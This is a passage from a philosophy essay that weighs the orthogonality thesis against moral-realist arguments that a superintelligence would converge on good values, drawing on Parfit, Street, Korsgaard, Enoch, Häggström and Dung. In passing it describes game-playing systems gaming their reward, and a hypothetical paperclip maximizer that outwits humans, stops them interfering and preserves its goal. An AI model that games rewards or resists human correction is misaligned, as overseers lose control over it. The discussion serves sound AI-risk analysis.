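His reply shows that the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truth can mean two things. It could mean that the superintelligence could answer moral questions correctly. That is probably true, but strong internalism doesn't imply that giving correct answers motivates anyone. The claim could also mean that the superintelligence would make moral judgements in the internalist's sense. Those judgements would motivate it, but we can't infer from its intelligence that it would make any. Häggström's own premise avoids the ambiguity by requiring that intelligent agents act on what they know, but that premise needs a defence that ordinary internalism doesn't provide.

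Some evidence suggests that people can lose moral motivation and still give good moral answers. Roskies discusses patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they score normally on intelligence tests and can judge what to do in social situations, but they don't reliably act on those judgments. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies interprets as a sign that they lack motivation. Her critics have replied that the patients lack moral concepts, use moral words insincerely, or are motivated after all. Only the last reply would help someone who expects a superintelligence to be moral, because the other two are consistent with the patients giving the right answers and not caring.

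### Could a superintelligence lack moral understanding?

Bostrom had replied differently in 2012. He argued that even if moral facts would motivate anyone who fully comprehended them, an agent with impeccable instrumental rationality might lack some faculty that full comprehension requires. A participant in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's views, pointed out that Bostrom needs to show only that it's possible for high intelligence not to guarantee the relevant moral beliefs. This is harder to refute than the claim that superintelligences would never acquire them.

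But an agent that can't comprehend moral facts might also fail to predict people. Suppose that moral truths motivate everyone who comprehends them, and that human behaviour depends heavily on those truths. An agent trying to turn the world into paperclips would need to predict how people would resist. It would predict badly if it didn't comprehend morality, and if it did, it would be motivated to spare them. Bostrom's missing faculty would then allow only some combinations of intelligence and goals. An agent without that faculty could still be brilliant at calculating digits of pi, but not at any project that required it to outwit humans, unless nobody noticed the project in time or the agent was so powerful that resistance didn't matter.

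This objection is weakest where it infers that an agent comprehends moral truth from its ability to predict moral behaviour. An atheist can predict that her neighbours will be in church on Sunday because she knows what they believe. A realist might answer that people sometimes reach new moral conclusions, as opponents of slavery did, and that we could have predicted this only by working out the truth ourselves. But Dung's professor can work out the truth too. The objection therefore succeeds only if the professor's kind of skill is enough to motivate an agent, and strong internalists have already said that it isn't.

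The claim that a paperclip maximizer "doesn't truly understand" morality can be a serious claim about what moral understanding is. An internalist who has always held that moral understanding involves motivation doesn't commit the "No True Scotsman" fallacy by applying that view to a machine. But the claim only relabels the machine, and doesn't help predict what it will do, unless the missing understanding makes it worse at something. Defenders of orthogonality can also rely on relabelling, by defining intelligence as instrumental rationality and then saying that moral blindness doesn't count against an agent's intelligence. That doesn't show that an agent can be morally blind and also good at everything else.

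The philosopher Peter Railton, as Dung reports, hypothesises that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other. If so, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might seriously damage its general intelligence. Roskies's patients don't refute this, because they learned about morality before their injuries. But Railton doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, and his hypothesis could be true of most ways of building an AI without being true of all of them.

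Dung thinks the evidence from machine learning suggests the opposite. Developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward very well, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned more reward than playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence.

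## Must a rational agent respond to moral reasons?

A realist can give up the claim that moral knowledge always motivates and still hold that an agent who ignores a good reason is irrational. The standard example comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit, who believed some things objectively matter. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows he will regret the choice once Tuesday arrives, but this doesn't bother him.

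Parfit thinks the man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs only the claim that the man could still be intelligent. The man could find an excellent surgeon, negotiate a good price and get the hospital to book him in on the right day. He would have all the instrumental rationality he needs but lack full rationality, which also requires responding correctly to whatever reasons there are, including reasons about which ends to have. Bostrom concentrates on instrumental rationality because it is the most useful kind for predicting what a system will do.

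Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains that the man's mistake goes beyond inconsistency. Pain feels the same on Tuesdays as on other days, so he ought to treat it the same. But he could do that by becoming indifferent to agony every day, which might only make him "more consistently irrational". Parfit's deeper complaint is that agony is worth avoiding and that a rational person responds to this fact, whatever they want. A paperclip maximizer can value Tuesday's paperclips exactly as much as Wednesday's, so it avoids the charge of inconsistency, but the deeper complaint could still be made against it.

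The example is also about prudence, because the man neglects his own pain. Parfit argued separately for caring about other people. If pain matters because of how it feels, it matters just as much when it comes later or when someone else feels it. Anyone who cares about their own future pain for this reason therefore has no good basis for ignoring other people's. But a paperclip maximizer may feel no pain, and it needn't care about its own future except as a means to more paperclips, so it never accepts the argument's premise.

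### What did Parfit expect to converge?

In *On What Matters*, Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He feared that lasting disagreement among thoughtful people would threaten the view that anything matters.

Baumann (2018) explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* that Parfit tried to show that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree about which acts are right. In his versions, Kantians favour the principles everyone could rationally will, consequentialists favour those that would make things go best, and contractualists favour those nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit concluded that they were all "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann objects that they would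 still disagree about why the right acts are right.

That disagreement wouldn't matter much for predicting a machine that acted on the shared verdicts. But Parfit's claim is about beliefs, and a superintelligence could agree with him about which acts are right and still make paperclips. Parfit's view of reasons allows for this. He thinks everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever they want, and the man in his example ignores that reason. A realist might count a fixed desire for paperclips as a distorting influence, but then Parfit's claim wouldn't apply to the maximizer.

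The philosopher Michael Smith thought we could have some confidence that the desires of fully rational creatures would converge. Because this claim is about desires, it is closer to what the convergence objection needs. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith doesn't adequately support it. Even if Smith is right, his claim is about creatures that are already fully rational, and defenders of orthogonality don't have to say that a paperclip maximizer is one.

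A further difficulty is that Parfit thought moral facts had no causal effects. Chappell shares this view in *Knowing What Matters* and accepts that it raises a hard question for realists. If moral facts can't cause our moral beliefs in the way that a table causes us to see it, why should we think that our own moral view, out of all the coherent ones, is correct? Parfit's answer, quoted in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), was that we know too little to assume that every possible cause of our beliefs would have been unrelated to their truth.

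This may be a reasonable defence of human moral knowledge. But someone who thinks every superintelligence would be moral needs a much stronger claim. Every possible way of producing a superintelligence, including deliberate attempts to build a paperclip maximizer, would have to give it motives that match the moral facts, even though those facts can't influence the process.

### Sharon Street's coherent eccentrics

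The philosopher Sharon Street denies that Parfit's man has to be irrational. In her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she defends "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but consistent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her argument and replies to it.

Street points out that if the man starts caring about his pain when Tuesday arrives, he works against himself, arranging the operation on Monday and trying to get out of it on Tuesday, almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. If he instead stays indifferent on Tuesdays, he is consistent, and Street thinks he no longer seems so irrational when we imagine him in detail. He might experience the pain calmly, as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals, and so not really suffer.

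The reply is that this man's preferences may have nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. A better test would keep the experience of pain the same on both days, by offering him either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday after tricking him into believing it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

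This is a good defence of Parfit's verdict, but it doesn't show that the man is bad at reasoning. He can understand both options perfectly and choose the one he prefers. The man who changes his mind every Tuesday wastes effort undoing his own plans, but a paperclip maximizer with a constant goal doesn't have this practical problem. So defenders of orthogonality don't need Street to be right about rationality. A realist can insist that coherent eccentrics are making a terrible mistake and still admit that they could exist.

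### From future Tuesdays to paperclips

Some realists have turned Parfit's example into an argument against the orthogonality thesis:

1. If moral realism is true, some aims are worth having and others, such as making paperclips, are not.
2. A superintelligence would reason well about everything, so it would discover which aims are worth having.
3. A rational agent that discovers that its aim isn't worth having will give it up.
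4. So a superintelligence would give up making paperclips and pursue something worthwhile.

They add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves little. We can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to be like that.

The third premise is ambiguous. If "rational" means fully rational, the premise is true by definition, but we can't assume that a superintelligence would be fully rational. If it means instrumentally rational, the premise is false, because giving up paperclips rarely leads to more of them. The comparison with evolution fails in the same way as the one with 2 + 2 = 5. Someone who rejects evolution will make bad predictions, for instance about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, but an agent needn't make bad predictions just because it doesn't care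 about suffering.

Defenders of the argument also expect that a machine that felt pleasure would recognize from its own experience that pleasure is worth having. Some machines might, but a paperclip maximizer need not feel anything. Even a machine that came to want its own pleasure would not care about ours unless it was also moved by Parfit's argument about other people.

Humans do give up aims after reflecting on them, which is a better point in the argument's favour. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers put a cause above food. He also suggests, more plausibly, that some process separate from an AI's reasoning, such as the choice of a reward in training, may determine its goals, while human goals may be more open to reasoning.

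Häggström thinks that humans try out different aims because we don't know clearly what our final goals are, and that this flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence. The closest human equivalent he can find to a maximizer's dedication is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin. But many addicts wish they could stop, because they also want other things. A paperclip maximizer has no other final goal that could make it regret this one.

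### The Kantian case

*What might superintelligences value?*, a short essay from Oxford University Press, contrasts the followers of David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans think that learning about the world can show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. Kantians, according to the essay, think that reason can also guide what we want, that some things are worth wanting, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge.

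One reader complained that this misrepresents both philosophers. Hume would agree that you stop wanting to drink a glass of gin when you learn it contains gasoline, and Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal, so it doesn't give everyone a particular end. The gin example is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the drinker's final goal hasn't changed. The point about Kant is more serious, since agents could all obey a formal principle and still want very different things.

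The essay grants that a "myopic machine" could be superintelligent in the practical sense of being extremely good at getting what it wants, without being a rational agent in the Kantian sense. The possibility of such a machine is enough for the orthogonality thesis to hold. But Kant's view might still matter to people who want to build a friendly superintelligence. According to the essay, a superintelligence could reliably benefit us only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that can fail and experiences that can be distressing. That understanding would make it a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents.

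According to the essay, every rational agent wants knowledge because it helps with almost any goal. In trying to understand the universe, a superintelligence might discover God or some cosmic purpose, and the discovery might transform its desires. We can't assume that this purpose would include us. A machine designed to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside for something higher, leaving us worse off than if nobody had tried to make it friendly.

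This should worry realists who find convergence reassuring. If the essay is right, convergence threatens Yudkowsky's claim that people can build a nice AI, but leaves myopic machines with pointless goals as dangerous as before. Still, it isn't obvious that a reliably friendly machine has to understand us from the inside, since a doctor can treat a kind of pain she has never felt.

### Agents and shmagents

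The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to show that moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent. Her approach is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Constitutivism doesn't need the independent moral facts that robust realists believe in. But if it is right, it threatens the orthogonality thesis more directly than robust realism does, because its norms would apply to anything that acts.

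*Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy* (Baiasu, 2016) examines the argument of Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*. Korsgaard argues that people have practical identities that give them reasons to act. Juliet is a Capulet, for example, but falling in love with a Montague may convince her that being a Capulet doesn't matter. She can question any particular identity in this way, but she can't do without all of them, because she would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard concludes that Juliet needs some identity because she is human, a reflective animal who needs reasons to act. Her reasons therefore depend on her valuing her own humanity, and valuing it means having a moral identity.

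Baiasu thinks this argument needs more work. On his reading of Korsgaard, someone can have the ability to reflect, and so be an agent, without valuing that ability. A paperclip maximizer is even further from Korsgaard's starting point, because it needn't ask whether it has a reason to make paperclips, the way Juliet asks whether being a Capulet gives her a reason to act.

Michael Smith starts from something closer to instrumental rationality. He thinks of an agent as something whose function is to realise its desires. An ideal agent would know the world and be able to satisfy its desires, whatever they were, which sounds like a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Smith then argues that an ideal agent must also desire to help and not to interfere. Baiasu doubts that analysing the concept of an agent can establish such a substantial conclusion, because analysis only makes explicit what the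 concept already contains. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to help people when this led to more paperclips, but it's hard to see why it would have to value helping them for its own sake.

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that nothing counts as an agent unless it follows certain norms. Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim or norm constitutivists consider essential. We can imagine a shmagent that plans and gets things done as well as any agent.

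Constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable. If you stop playing chess, its rules no longer apply to you, but you can't stop being an agent in the same way. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is looking for reasons, which is something agents do.

This may be a good reply to a philosopher who asks the question, but a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to ask it. If planning and acting are enough to make the maximizer an agent, constitutivists still have to show that agency rules out its goal. If they aren't, the maximizer is a shmagent, and it can still take people apart for their atoms.

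### Do the arguments use two senses of intelligence?

Yudkowsky replies similarly to philosophers who use "thick" definitions of intelligence, on which an agent counts as intelligent only if its ends are reasonable. The label does not change what a machine can do. In his unfinished notes, he says his claims about powerful agents cover anything that can invent advanced technology and use it in long-term strategies, whether or not a philosopher thinks it is conscious or responds properly to moral arguments.

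Yudkowsky calls such definitions "contrived", which would be unfair to Parfit, who called his Tuesday man irrational long before Bostrom discussed the example. Parfit may well be right about what rationality is, but we would still have to show that a powerful machine would be rational in his sense, and its power alone doesn't show this.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people who warn about AI conflate two kinds of intelligence. As Häggström reports, they think the usual case for AI risk depends on the premises that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They say the first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers virtually every cognitive ability, while the second concerns only skill at achieving goals. On their view, a machine with superhuman general intelligence would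 also be superhuman at ethics, so it would see that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips.

Häggström answers that both premises require only skill at achieving goals. This seems right, since a machine that is good enough at achieving its goals may also be good at stopping us from interfering. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but expects it to judge any alternative by the goal it already has, as Gandhi judged the pill.

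Occasionally, an agent could serve its old goal by switching to a new one. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip maximizer, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer complies, the more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its goal, but only because this leads to more paperclips.

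Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine that plays Go could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts, but intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as discover true ones. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. And if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it's false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

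A realist will object that this isn't what "better" means, and Häggström recognises the problem. But he doesn't need this definition, because the machine can agree that keeping promises is better in the ordinary sense and still choose whatever wins at Go.

### From "must" to "probably"

Critics of the orthogonality thesis can argue more modestly that the superintelligences people actually build will probably have decent values. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, and language models learn from a lot of human writing about right and wrong. If we knew how to give such a system any goal we liked, we could also train it to behave well.

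Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing an AI's final goal as a point that may move as the AI reflects. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the point could settle almost anywhere, while the strongest version of the convergence objection suggests that it would always settle on the true morality. There may instead be a limited number of places where it could settle. Developers would then have to find out which of these were good and start the AI close enough to a good one.

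Railton hypothesizes that moral and general learning depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, decent values are more likely. Dung admits that the hypothesis conflicts with the spirit of the orthogonality thesis, because a superintelligence would very likely be moral even if it didn't have to be.

Dung again replies that moral ability isn't the same as moral motivation. To refute the thesis, he says, someone would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. But Railton writes about being "appropriately responsive" to ethically relevant features, which may involve more than answering moral questions correctly. If it includes caring about those features, Dung's reply doesn't fully answer Railton. Dung's evidence comes from systems that learn by reward, and he isn't sure that it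 applies to systems trained in other ways, since it is harder to say what their final goals would be.

We also can't infer from a model's good behaviour that it responds to moral reasons. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that a self-driving car avoids people because of its programming, not because it intends to do what is right. Lu thinks the same is true of language models that refuse harmful requests because of constraints their developers imposed. This distinction matters to the convergence objection because developers who can train a model to behave well may also be able to train it to behave badly.

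Evidence about current models can therefore change how likely we think developers are to build a paperclip maximizer, but it does not affect the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that such an agent be possible. Railton's hypothesis threatens the strong form more. If an AI needed some special arrangement to become generally intelligent without caring about morality, a paperclip maximizer would have to be more complicated than its goal requires.
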